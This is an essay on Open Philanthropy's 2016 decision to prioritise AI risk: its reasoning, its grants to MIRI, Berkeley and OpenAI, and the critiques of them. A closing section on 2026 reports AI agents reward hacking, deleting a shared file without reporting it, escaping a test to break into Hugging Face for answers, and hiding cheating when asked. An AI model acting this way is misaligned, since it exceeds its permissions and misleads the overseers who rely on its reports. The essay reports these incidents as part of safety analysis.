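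Karnofsky admitted that he hadn't investigated many of the alternatives to his satisfaction. His advisers had spent months listing the open problems in AI, and nobody had done the same for energy or manufacturing, so AI's path naturally looked clearer. Covid-19 showed four years later that he was right to make an exception for pandemics. He ranked AI above pandemics without thinking it more likely, so the ranking had to depend on other factors, including the unusually wide gap he saw between AI's best and worst outcomes.

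### Neglectedness

Although many people worked on AI in 2016, few worked on its risks. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had found only a few small organisations working on them, several of them brand new. MIRI had raised about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million. Karnofsky noted that most such groups had ties to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. He wanted top AI researchers to lead the work on risks, but their field gave them little incentive to do so.

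There was some sign that money could change this. Applicants to the 2015 grant competition that Open Philanthropy co-funded had asked for nearly $100 million in total. Some may have relabeled work they already wanted to do, but others presumably would not have taken up the subject without the offer of funding.

The biggest private funder, Elon Musk, had turned most of his attention to OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He also saw a gap in policy research and wanted institutions to work out how governments, companies and researchers should act if transformative AI seemed to be coming.

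Karnofsky worried that the AI labs might fill these gaps themselves. Several well-funded labs had said they wanted to reduce the risks, and if they pursued every useful line of research, Open Philanthropy's grants would be unnecessary. This worry was reasonable for technical research, which labs are well placed to do, but less so for policy research, because a company that sells AI may not give impartial advice on how to govern it.

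A year later, few new funders had entered the field. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, said that neglectedness still looked "really high" (Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*).

### Tractability

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and even 20 years is a long time to prepare for something nobody understands well. He had previously given a lot of weight to the argument that advanced AI would be built so differently from existing AI that early technical work was very unlikely to be relevant.

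Karnofsky gave two reasons for changing his mind. If transformative AI came within 20 years, researchers would probably build it with methods closer to those they already had, so early work had a better chance of being relevant. He had also talked to more people about specific technical problems, and now thought many of those problems were worth working on regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

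The argument about timing is sound, but it applies only if AI comes soon. Anyone who relies on it also has to accept the 10% discount, and can't count the benefits of early work in futures where AI comes later. Open Philanthropy seems to have accepted this. According to Dewey, by 2017 one of its main criteria for a grant was whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about 20 years.

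Karnofsky listed several problems that researchers could start on at once, including getting AI systems to learn people's values by observing them, building systems that don't try to seize control of their own rewards, making trained networks easier to understand, and getting systems to notice when conditions have changed. This work might reduce accident risks directly or lead to better methods later. It would also give new researchers specific problems to work on, which would help the field grow.

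In June 2016 he got a much better list to point to. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
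- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping, and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learns its habits in an office, where they are safe, and then uses them on a factory floor, where they are not.

Side effects show why these problems are harder than they look. Programmers could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else it might damage. They could instead penalise any difference between the room's current state and its starting state, but then the robot would try to prevent *all* change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because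 doing nothing then means dropping it. Amodei and colleagues suggested several ways forward, such as training a robot on many tasks so that it learns which side effects people generally dislike. Researchers could test all of these ideas on existing systems, and so get the feedback that Karnofsky had found missing from the Singularity Institute's plan.

Karnofsky (2016) recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in a blog post of the same name, to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks were. The paper was good evidence that researchers could do useful work, but it was not very independent, because four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, including the three who had helped most with his forecast. It also avoided the extreme scenarios that made the cause important, because its authors thought that discussing them could lead to needless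 speculation. A reader could therefore accept all its claims and still doubt that research on examples such as cleaning robots would help prevent a catastrophe. A critique, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), compared three of the problems with real cases and looked for aspects of them that this kind of framework handles badly.

Karnofsky saw a benefit even if the research came to nothing, because his main near-term goal was to get more people, especially those with technical backgrounds, thinking about the risks. A field of trained researchers would still exist after a project failed. Dewey added that nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future, but Open Philanthropy could at least track how fast the field was growing. This is weak feedback, since a field can grow for years without making anyone safer.

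Karnofsky planned to look for grants that would support existing groups working on the risks of advanced AI, and to pay for technical research through academic centres, workshops, calls for proposals and grants to individuals. He also planned to fund independent policy analysis, and fellowships for people who would understand both AI research and the risks of AI. He expected that it might be a long time before Open Philanthropy gave large amounts to this work.

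### Regulation and publicity

Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good. He believed that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. It might slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. If Open Philanthropy paid people to think about misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which might lead to regulation too early.

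Karnofsky was equally wary of the press because he thought warnings about AI had already led to exaggerated coverage, which could encourage premature regulation. AI researchers were the people he most needed to win over, and those who opposed the regulation might become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

His answer was to fund careful analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if that analysis only made the case against regulation for the foreseeable future. He thought that governments might act too early with or without Open Philanthropy. They were starting to take an interest, and that summer the White House asked the public for information on "safety and control issues for AI", according to MIRI's newsletter. Karnofsky wrote much less about the danger that governments might act too late. That fits his view that the AI systems of 2016 were harmless, but it fits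 less well with his view that transformative AI might be less than 20 years away.

### The premises in 2026

Reward hacking is now common enough for testers to publish rankings. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a case very similar to that of the robot and the vase, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted something another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

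An incident in July 2026 came closer to Karnofsky's own example. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that a group of OpenAI agents had escaped from a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks had all cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In August, Stokel-Walker described another British evaluation, in which agents took unauthorised actions online (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

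Karnofsky was clearly right that capable systems would exploit the gap between the goal people set and the goal they meant. He feared that this fault might stay hidden until a system was powerful. So far that mostly hasn't happened, and testers have caught a lot of cheating before it could do catastrophic harm. Still, the low scores in Gray Swan's table are less reassuring than they look, because the system in Karnofsky's example would also have passed its tests.

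Evidence about catastrophic accidents is harder to find. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where he helped write *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It rated the risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the risk will rise as the models become more capable,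 unless the safeguards improve too.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from automated AI research to be low for Anthropic's July models, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The cause is much less neglected than it was in 2016. Government testers, outside evaluators and AI companies now do work that hardly anyone did then, and Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* treats the funding of such work as a distinct sector of philanthropy. But the problem has also grown, and the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours still thinks that far too few people are working on it (*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*). Karnofsky feared that the labs might make outsiders redundant, but outsiders are still useful, as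 METR's criticisms of Anthropic show.

At least some early technical work proved relevant, which supports Karnofsky's change of mind about such work. In 2017 Dewey highlighted a joint project by OpenAI and DeepMind in which an AI system learned from people's ratings of its behaviour. Open Philanthropy had not funded it. Versions of the method later became a standard part of training chatbots, making them better behaved, more helpful and easier to sell. The method has not solved the problem, since AI systems still cheat.

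Regulation is no longer a distant prospect. By October 2026 Anthropic had drafted its own AI bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft shows how far an AI company's position can be from Karnofsky's 2016 view that regulation would be premature, though Karnofsky may not share the company's position.

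## Hits-based giving and the early reactions

Karnofsky accepted that work on AI risk might prove futile. He could still make it a priority because he did not expect most good philanthropy to succeed. He had explained why in *Hits-based giving*, a post he wrote for Open Philanthropy a month before the announcement.

In that post he compared grants by expected value, which means multiplying the good each possible outcome would do by its probability and adding up the results. He imagined two grants of $1 million, one of which was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, he considered them equally good. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if a success would do enough good.

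### Why risky grants might do more good

Karnofsky thought the rule would often lead to risky grants, although the rule itself favours neither risky grants nor safe ones. He based this view partly on the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded the farming research that many people believe set off the Green Revolution, which Wikipedia credits with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick had paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when, according to one historian, nobody else would. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects and did not claim that every such effect was good.

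The obvious objection to these examples is survivorship bias, since people remember the gambles that succeeded and forget the rest. Karnofsky raised it himself in a footnote and replied that he had not picked his examples from a huge field, because before their gifts the donors would probably all have been on fairly short lists of the leading philanthropists interested in their issues. That argument limits how many donors there were to choose from on each issue, but not how many issues there were or how many failed projects each donor funded.

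The size of the Green Revolution is a better reply. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves even 1% of the credit for saving a billion lives, it saved 10 million, as many as 20,000 of the safe grants in Karnofsky's example would save. One such success would make up for a great many failures. But a funder also has to recognise promising gambles beforehand, and a handful of famous successes doesn't help much with that.

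His other two grounds concerned foundations as institutions. He argued that philanthropists usually have less money than governments or investors, but don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so they can support ideas that are unproven or will take decades to matter. He also compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few very successful companies pay for all the failures. An important difference is that a venture capitalist eventually learns whether a company made money, and investors who dislike the results can go elsewhere, whereas a foundation has neither check.

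### The safeguards he set aside

Karnofsky decided to drop any rule of careful giving that would systematically discourage the biggest successes, even if it was a good rule elsewhere. One such rule was to require strong evidence. Good evidence takes a lot of time and money to collect, so a cause with plenty of it has usually attracted other funders already. He stopped deferring to expert consensus for much the same reason. He still wanted to know what experts thought, and considered it a bad sign if none of them agreed with him. This test was easy to pass for AI because he counted anyone with a lot of experience with an issue as an expert.

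He also stopped expecting to justify every grant fully in writing, because he feared staff would avoid good grants that were hard to explain. Staff now recommended grants in internal documents, and other people prepared the public version after the decision-makers approved the basic idea.

His most contentious change concerned conflicts of interest and echo chambers. He acknowledged a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity when staff could not easily separate the case for a grant from their friendships. But his friends included some of the people whose opinions he valued most, and if he barred them from advising him or applying for grants, he might lose the few ideas that would do most of the good.

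Instead of a ban, he asked staff to disclose relevant connections to decision-makers, look hard for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues without such ties. He wanted them to understand the main issues themselves, as far as was practical, instead of relying on friends. They were also to consider both the best and worst plausible results of a grant, and to be suspicious of any idea so popular that somebody else should already have funded it. He wanted few people involved in each decision, since a compromise among many would probably be defensible but rarely outstanding. At the time, grants needed approval only from him and Cari Tuna.

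Some of these measures work against each other. Karnofsky hoped to find neglected ideas by placing great trust in a few well-informed people, which is also how an echo chamber forms. Outsiders also could not see most of the checks. They could read about some of the personal connections until August 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its relationships with partner organisations and revised the post accordingly.

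Karnofsky knew that this kind of giving could look arrogant, and sometimes be arrogant, but he thought outsiders could tell the difference. In his view, arrogant funders are certain they are right, jump to conclusions, and may deceive or coerce people for the sake of the cause. He wanted Open Philanthropy to admit its doubts, study the case against its own ideas and keep to common-sense ethics. His AI announcement does well on the first of these, ending with a list of reservations, one of which is that his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement might have reinforced his views too much. But a funder could meet all three standards and still back the wrong cause.

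### How a funder could tell that a bet was bad

If a funder expects most grants to fail, one failure is almost no evidence that a grant was a bad bet. Suppose a funder thinks a grant is equally likely to have a 10% chance of success or no chance at all. If the grant fails, the funder's probability that it had a 10% chance should fall only from 50% to 47%. Even if every grant had a 10% chance of success, ten in a row would fail about a third of the time. The probability of an unbroken run of failures would drop below 5% only at 29 grants.

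If the true chance of success in Karnofsky's example were 1%, the risky grant would prevent 50 deaths on average, a tenth as many as the safe one. Yet a funder making a few such grants a year could go a long time without noticing the mistake.

The problem is worse with AI because the grants share premises, such as a reasonable chance of transformative AI within 20 years, so a single mistake could make many of them fail. A prevented catastrophe is also much harder to observe than a better variety of wheat. In 2012 Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute for having no feedback loops. By 2016 he had changed his mind on three subjects, including the importance of metrics and feedback loops, according to Open Philanthropy's longer document.

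A bet can also be badly reasoned, whatever its outcome. The funder may have relied on a false premise, missed a strong counterargument, or paid for something that another donor was about to fund. Critics can look for such faults without waiting decades, but only in the reasoning they can see. Karnofsky promised to publish the main pros and cons of a decision, its key premises, the process behind it, and what readers could do to reach a confident view of their own. He admitted that this would often fail to convince people who did not already trust Open Philanthropy. Such disclosure gave outsiders a reasonable way to check the public part of the argument, but hardly any way to check the results.

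### Talks with AI researchers

Before announcing the new priority, Karnofsky's team sought the views of AI researchers outside its own circle, especially sceptics. Karnofsky reported that the team had asked for 35 conversations and held 25 by the time of the announcement. About three quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students or junior researchers.

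The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Two of the 25 people it spoke to (8%) were highly sceptical, and a few prominent researchers who it thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. If all ten people it didn't speak to were also strong sceptics, the share would rise to about a third. The true figure was probably much lower, since some of the ten may just have been busy.

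Most of the researchers seemed generally supportive, but most had spent little time on the question. Karnofsky had learned to give less weight to the silence of experts who had not examined the risks, and these researchers' support deserves less weight for the same reason. They were also talking to someone who might fund their field. Karnofsky reasonably concluded only that the conversations had made the team slightly more positive about the cause.

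The 2016 posts seem to have drawn little response from the wider public. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the philanthropy press that September, called AI risk a worthwhile opportunity for private donors because the research was risky and had little other funding. It also called Open Philanthropy "kind of a confusing entity" and remarked that transparency does not always lead to clarity. People argued more about the grants than about the theory behind them.

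### Berkeley and MIRI

The largest AI grant of 2016 went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a new research centre led by Stuart Russell. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the award of $5,555,550 over five years on 29 August. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to take up the subject. It knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks. Russell already had an excellent reputation, so the grant was a fairly conventional choice for a hits-based funder.

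Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. This was a real attempt to make the bet checkable, although the funder's own advisers would judge the centre's reputation. One result can't show that a 50% forecast was wrong, so Open Philanthropy would need many forecasts to learn how good its judgment was. The centre could also meet both conditions without making AI any safer.

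Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. MIRI was mainly working on "agent foundations", a highly theoretical study of how an ideal reasoner should behave. For example, it studied how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

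Open Philanthropy put a lot of effort into judging this work. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including the three who had done most to shape Karnofsky's forecast, reviewed the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and the team then met for a whole day.

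They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its approach had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research they might fund. The advisers thought it especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had persuaded Karnofsky to make AI a priority. They likened MIRI's total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

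Open Philanthropy therefore rejected a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It still gave MIRI a smaller grant because its assessment was uncertain, few other people worked on the problem, and MIRI had been one of the first to describe the value alignment problem in detail. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy felt it could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would signal its mixed opinion.

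MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable, but had more confidence in the work than the reviewers did. Two of the papers had led directly to a stronger result that the outside reviewers had not seen. MIRI had also predicted that, without much longer discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, but outsiders had no practical way to judge the research.

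One sceptic argued online that MIRI had received about as fair a hearing as it could, because Dewey had spent 100 hours on it and both he and Christiano had worked with MIRI before. The sceptic thought mediocre research was a more likely explanation than misunderstanding. He bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not take a more favourable view of the research, and later conceded. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a new grant of $3,750,000 over three years in October 2017, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. The bet clearly tested whether Open Philanthropy would change its mind, which is easier to observe than whether MIRI's research would make AI safer.

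### The first year's results

Karnofsky had promised to review the decision after about a year. His *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reported about $11 million in AI grants, roughly a tenth of everything Open Philanthropy recommended in 2016. Besides Berkeley and MIRI, the main recipients were the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, with $2.4 million, and the Future of Humanity Institute, with about $2 million. Pandemic preparedness, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare each received more than AI. The AI spending fitted the original plan, which had committed staff time more than money.

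He wrote that the team felt much better informed and still considered the cause highly promising, but added that "we don't think we can point to tangible impact of our work yet". Work in some other causes had already produced results. One grantee had helped pass an Illinois bill that it expected to reduce the state's prison population by about 3,000. Others had won promises from large food companies that would eventually benefit more than 250 million hens a year.

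In a cause with such a long horizon, a lack of results after one year is no sign of failure, and pandemic preparedness had none either. But the review could hardly have gone badly, because the achievements it listed were mostly grants made, posts written and people met. Karnofsky also said that the AI work had not required the team to cut or suspend any other top-priority work. That may understate its effect on other work, since at the start of 2016 he had given the time going to AI as one reason for not setting a goal for scientific research.

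### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for a far larger grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected to do more good through this partnership than through the money.

Open Philanthropy argued that its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. It said a close relationship with OpenAI would also help it respond to events it could not predict. It said that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house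 as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The OpenAI grant is consistent with the general idea of hits-based giving but fits poorly with two of Karnofsky's principles. He had preferred to back strong leaders with few conditions, but the main purpose of this grant was to influence the recipient. He had also advised funders to consider the worst plausible result. Open Philanthropy had published a section on risks and reservations for its $500,000 grant to MIRI, but its summary of the OpenAI grant, which was 60 times as large, has no such section. The summary mentions an earlier disagreement about how widely to share AI but doesn't discuss whether supporting OpenAI might speed up the development of dangerous systems.

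Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities "and/or" Open Philanthropy's own thinking. The second criterion is very easy to meet, since a funder who visits a leading AI lab every week will almost certainly learn something.

Ben Hoffman made the most detailed public criticism. He had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy for a year, according to *All of BenHoffman's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts. In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, he argued that GiveWell had earned trust by predicting how much good charities would do, without checking afterwards whether they had done it. He said GiveWell measured its success largely by how much money people gave on its advice. In his view, Open Philanthropy then used that trust to move into areas where results were even harder to check, and finally to seek control of an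 organisation without a specific plan for it. Hoffman wanted donors to wait for audited results before trusting it with more. He accepted that this would slow down good projects as well as bad ones.

Hoffman's demand for audits is hard to apply to AI, where waiting for final results could mean waiting too long. But his point about measuring inputs fits the first-year review well. He did think the grant might slightly improve matters at OpenAI. The personal ties worried him in the absence of a clear and compelling case for the grant, but they were not his central objection.

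Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, also questioned what OpenAI was getting from the grant. Its backers had already pledged $1 billion, so $30 million was only 3% of that. He concluded that Open Philanthropy's real contribution was its reputation, which it lent by endorsing OpenAI as a safety organisation. Commenters objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and plenty of talent, and that a pledge did not guarantee the money. Hoffman replied that if OpenAI did need the money, the grant would help it grow, which would be worse. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he had argued that the company's existence increased the danger. His reply depends on that argument, but Open Philanthropy's published summary left out the risk he identified.

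Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025. In later online arguments about the OpenAI grant, one critic wanted independent outsiders to re-examine the major decisions Karnofsky had been involved in. A defender replied that Karnofsky had used his board seat to get OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that it is hard to tell what difference any one board member makes.
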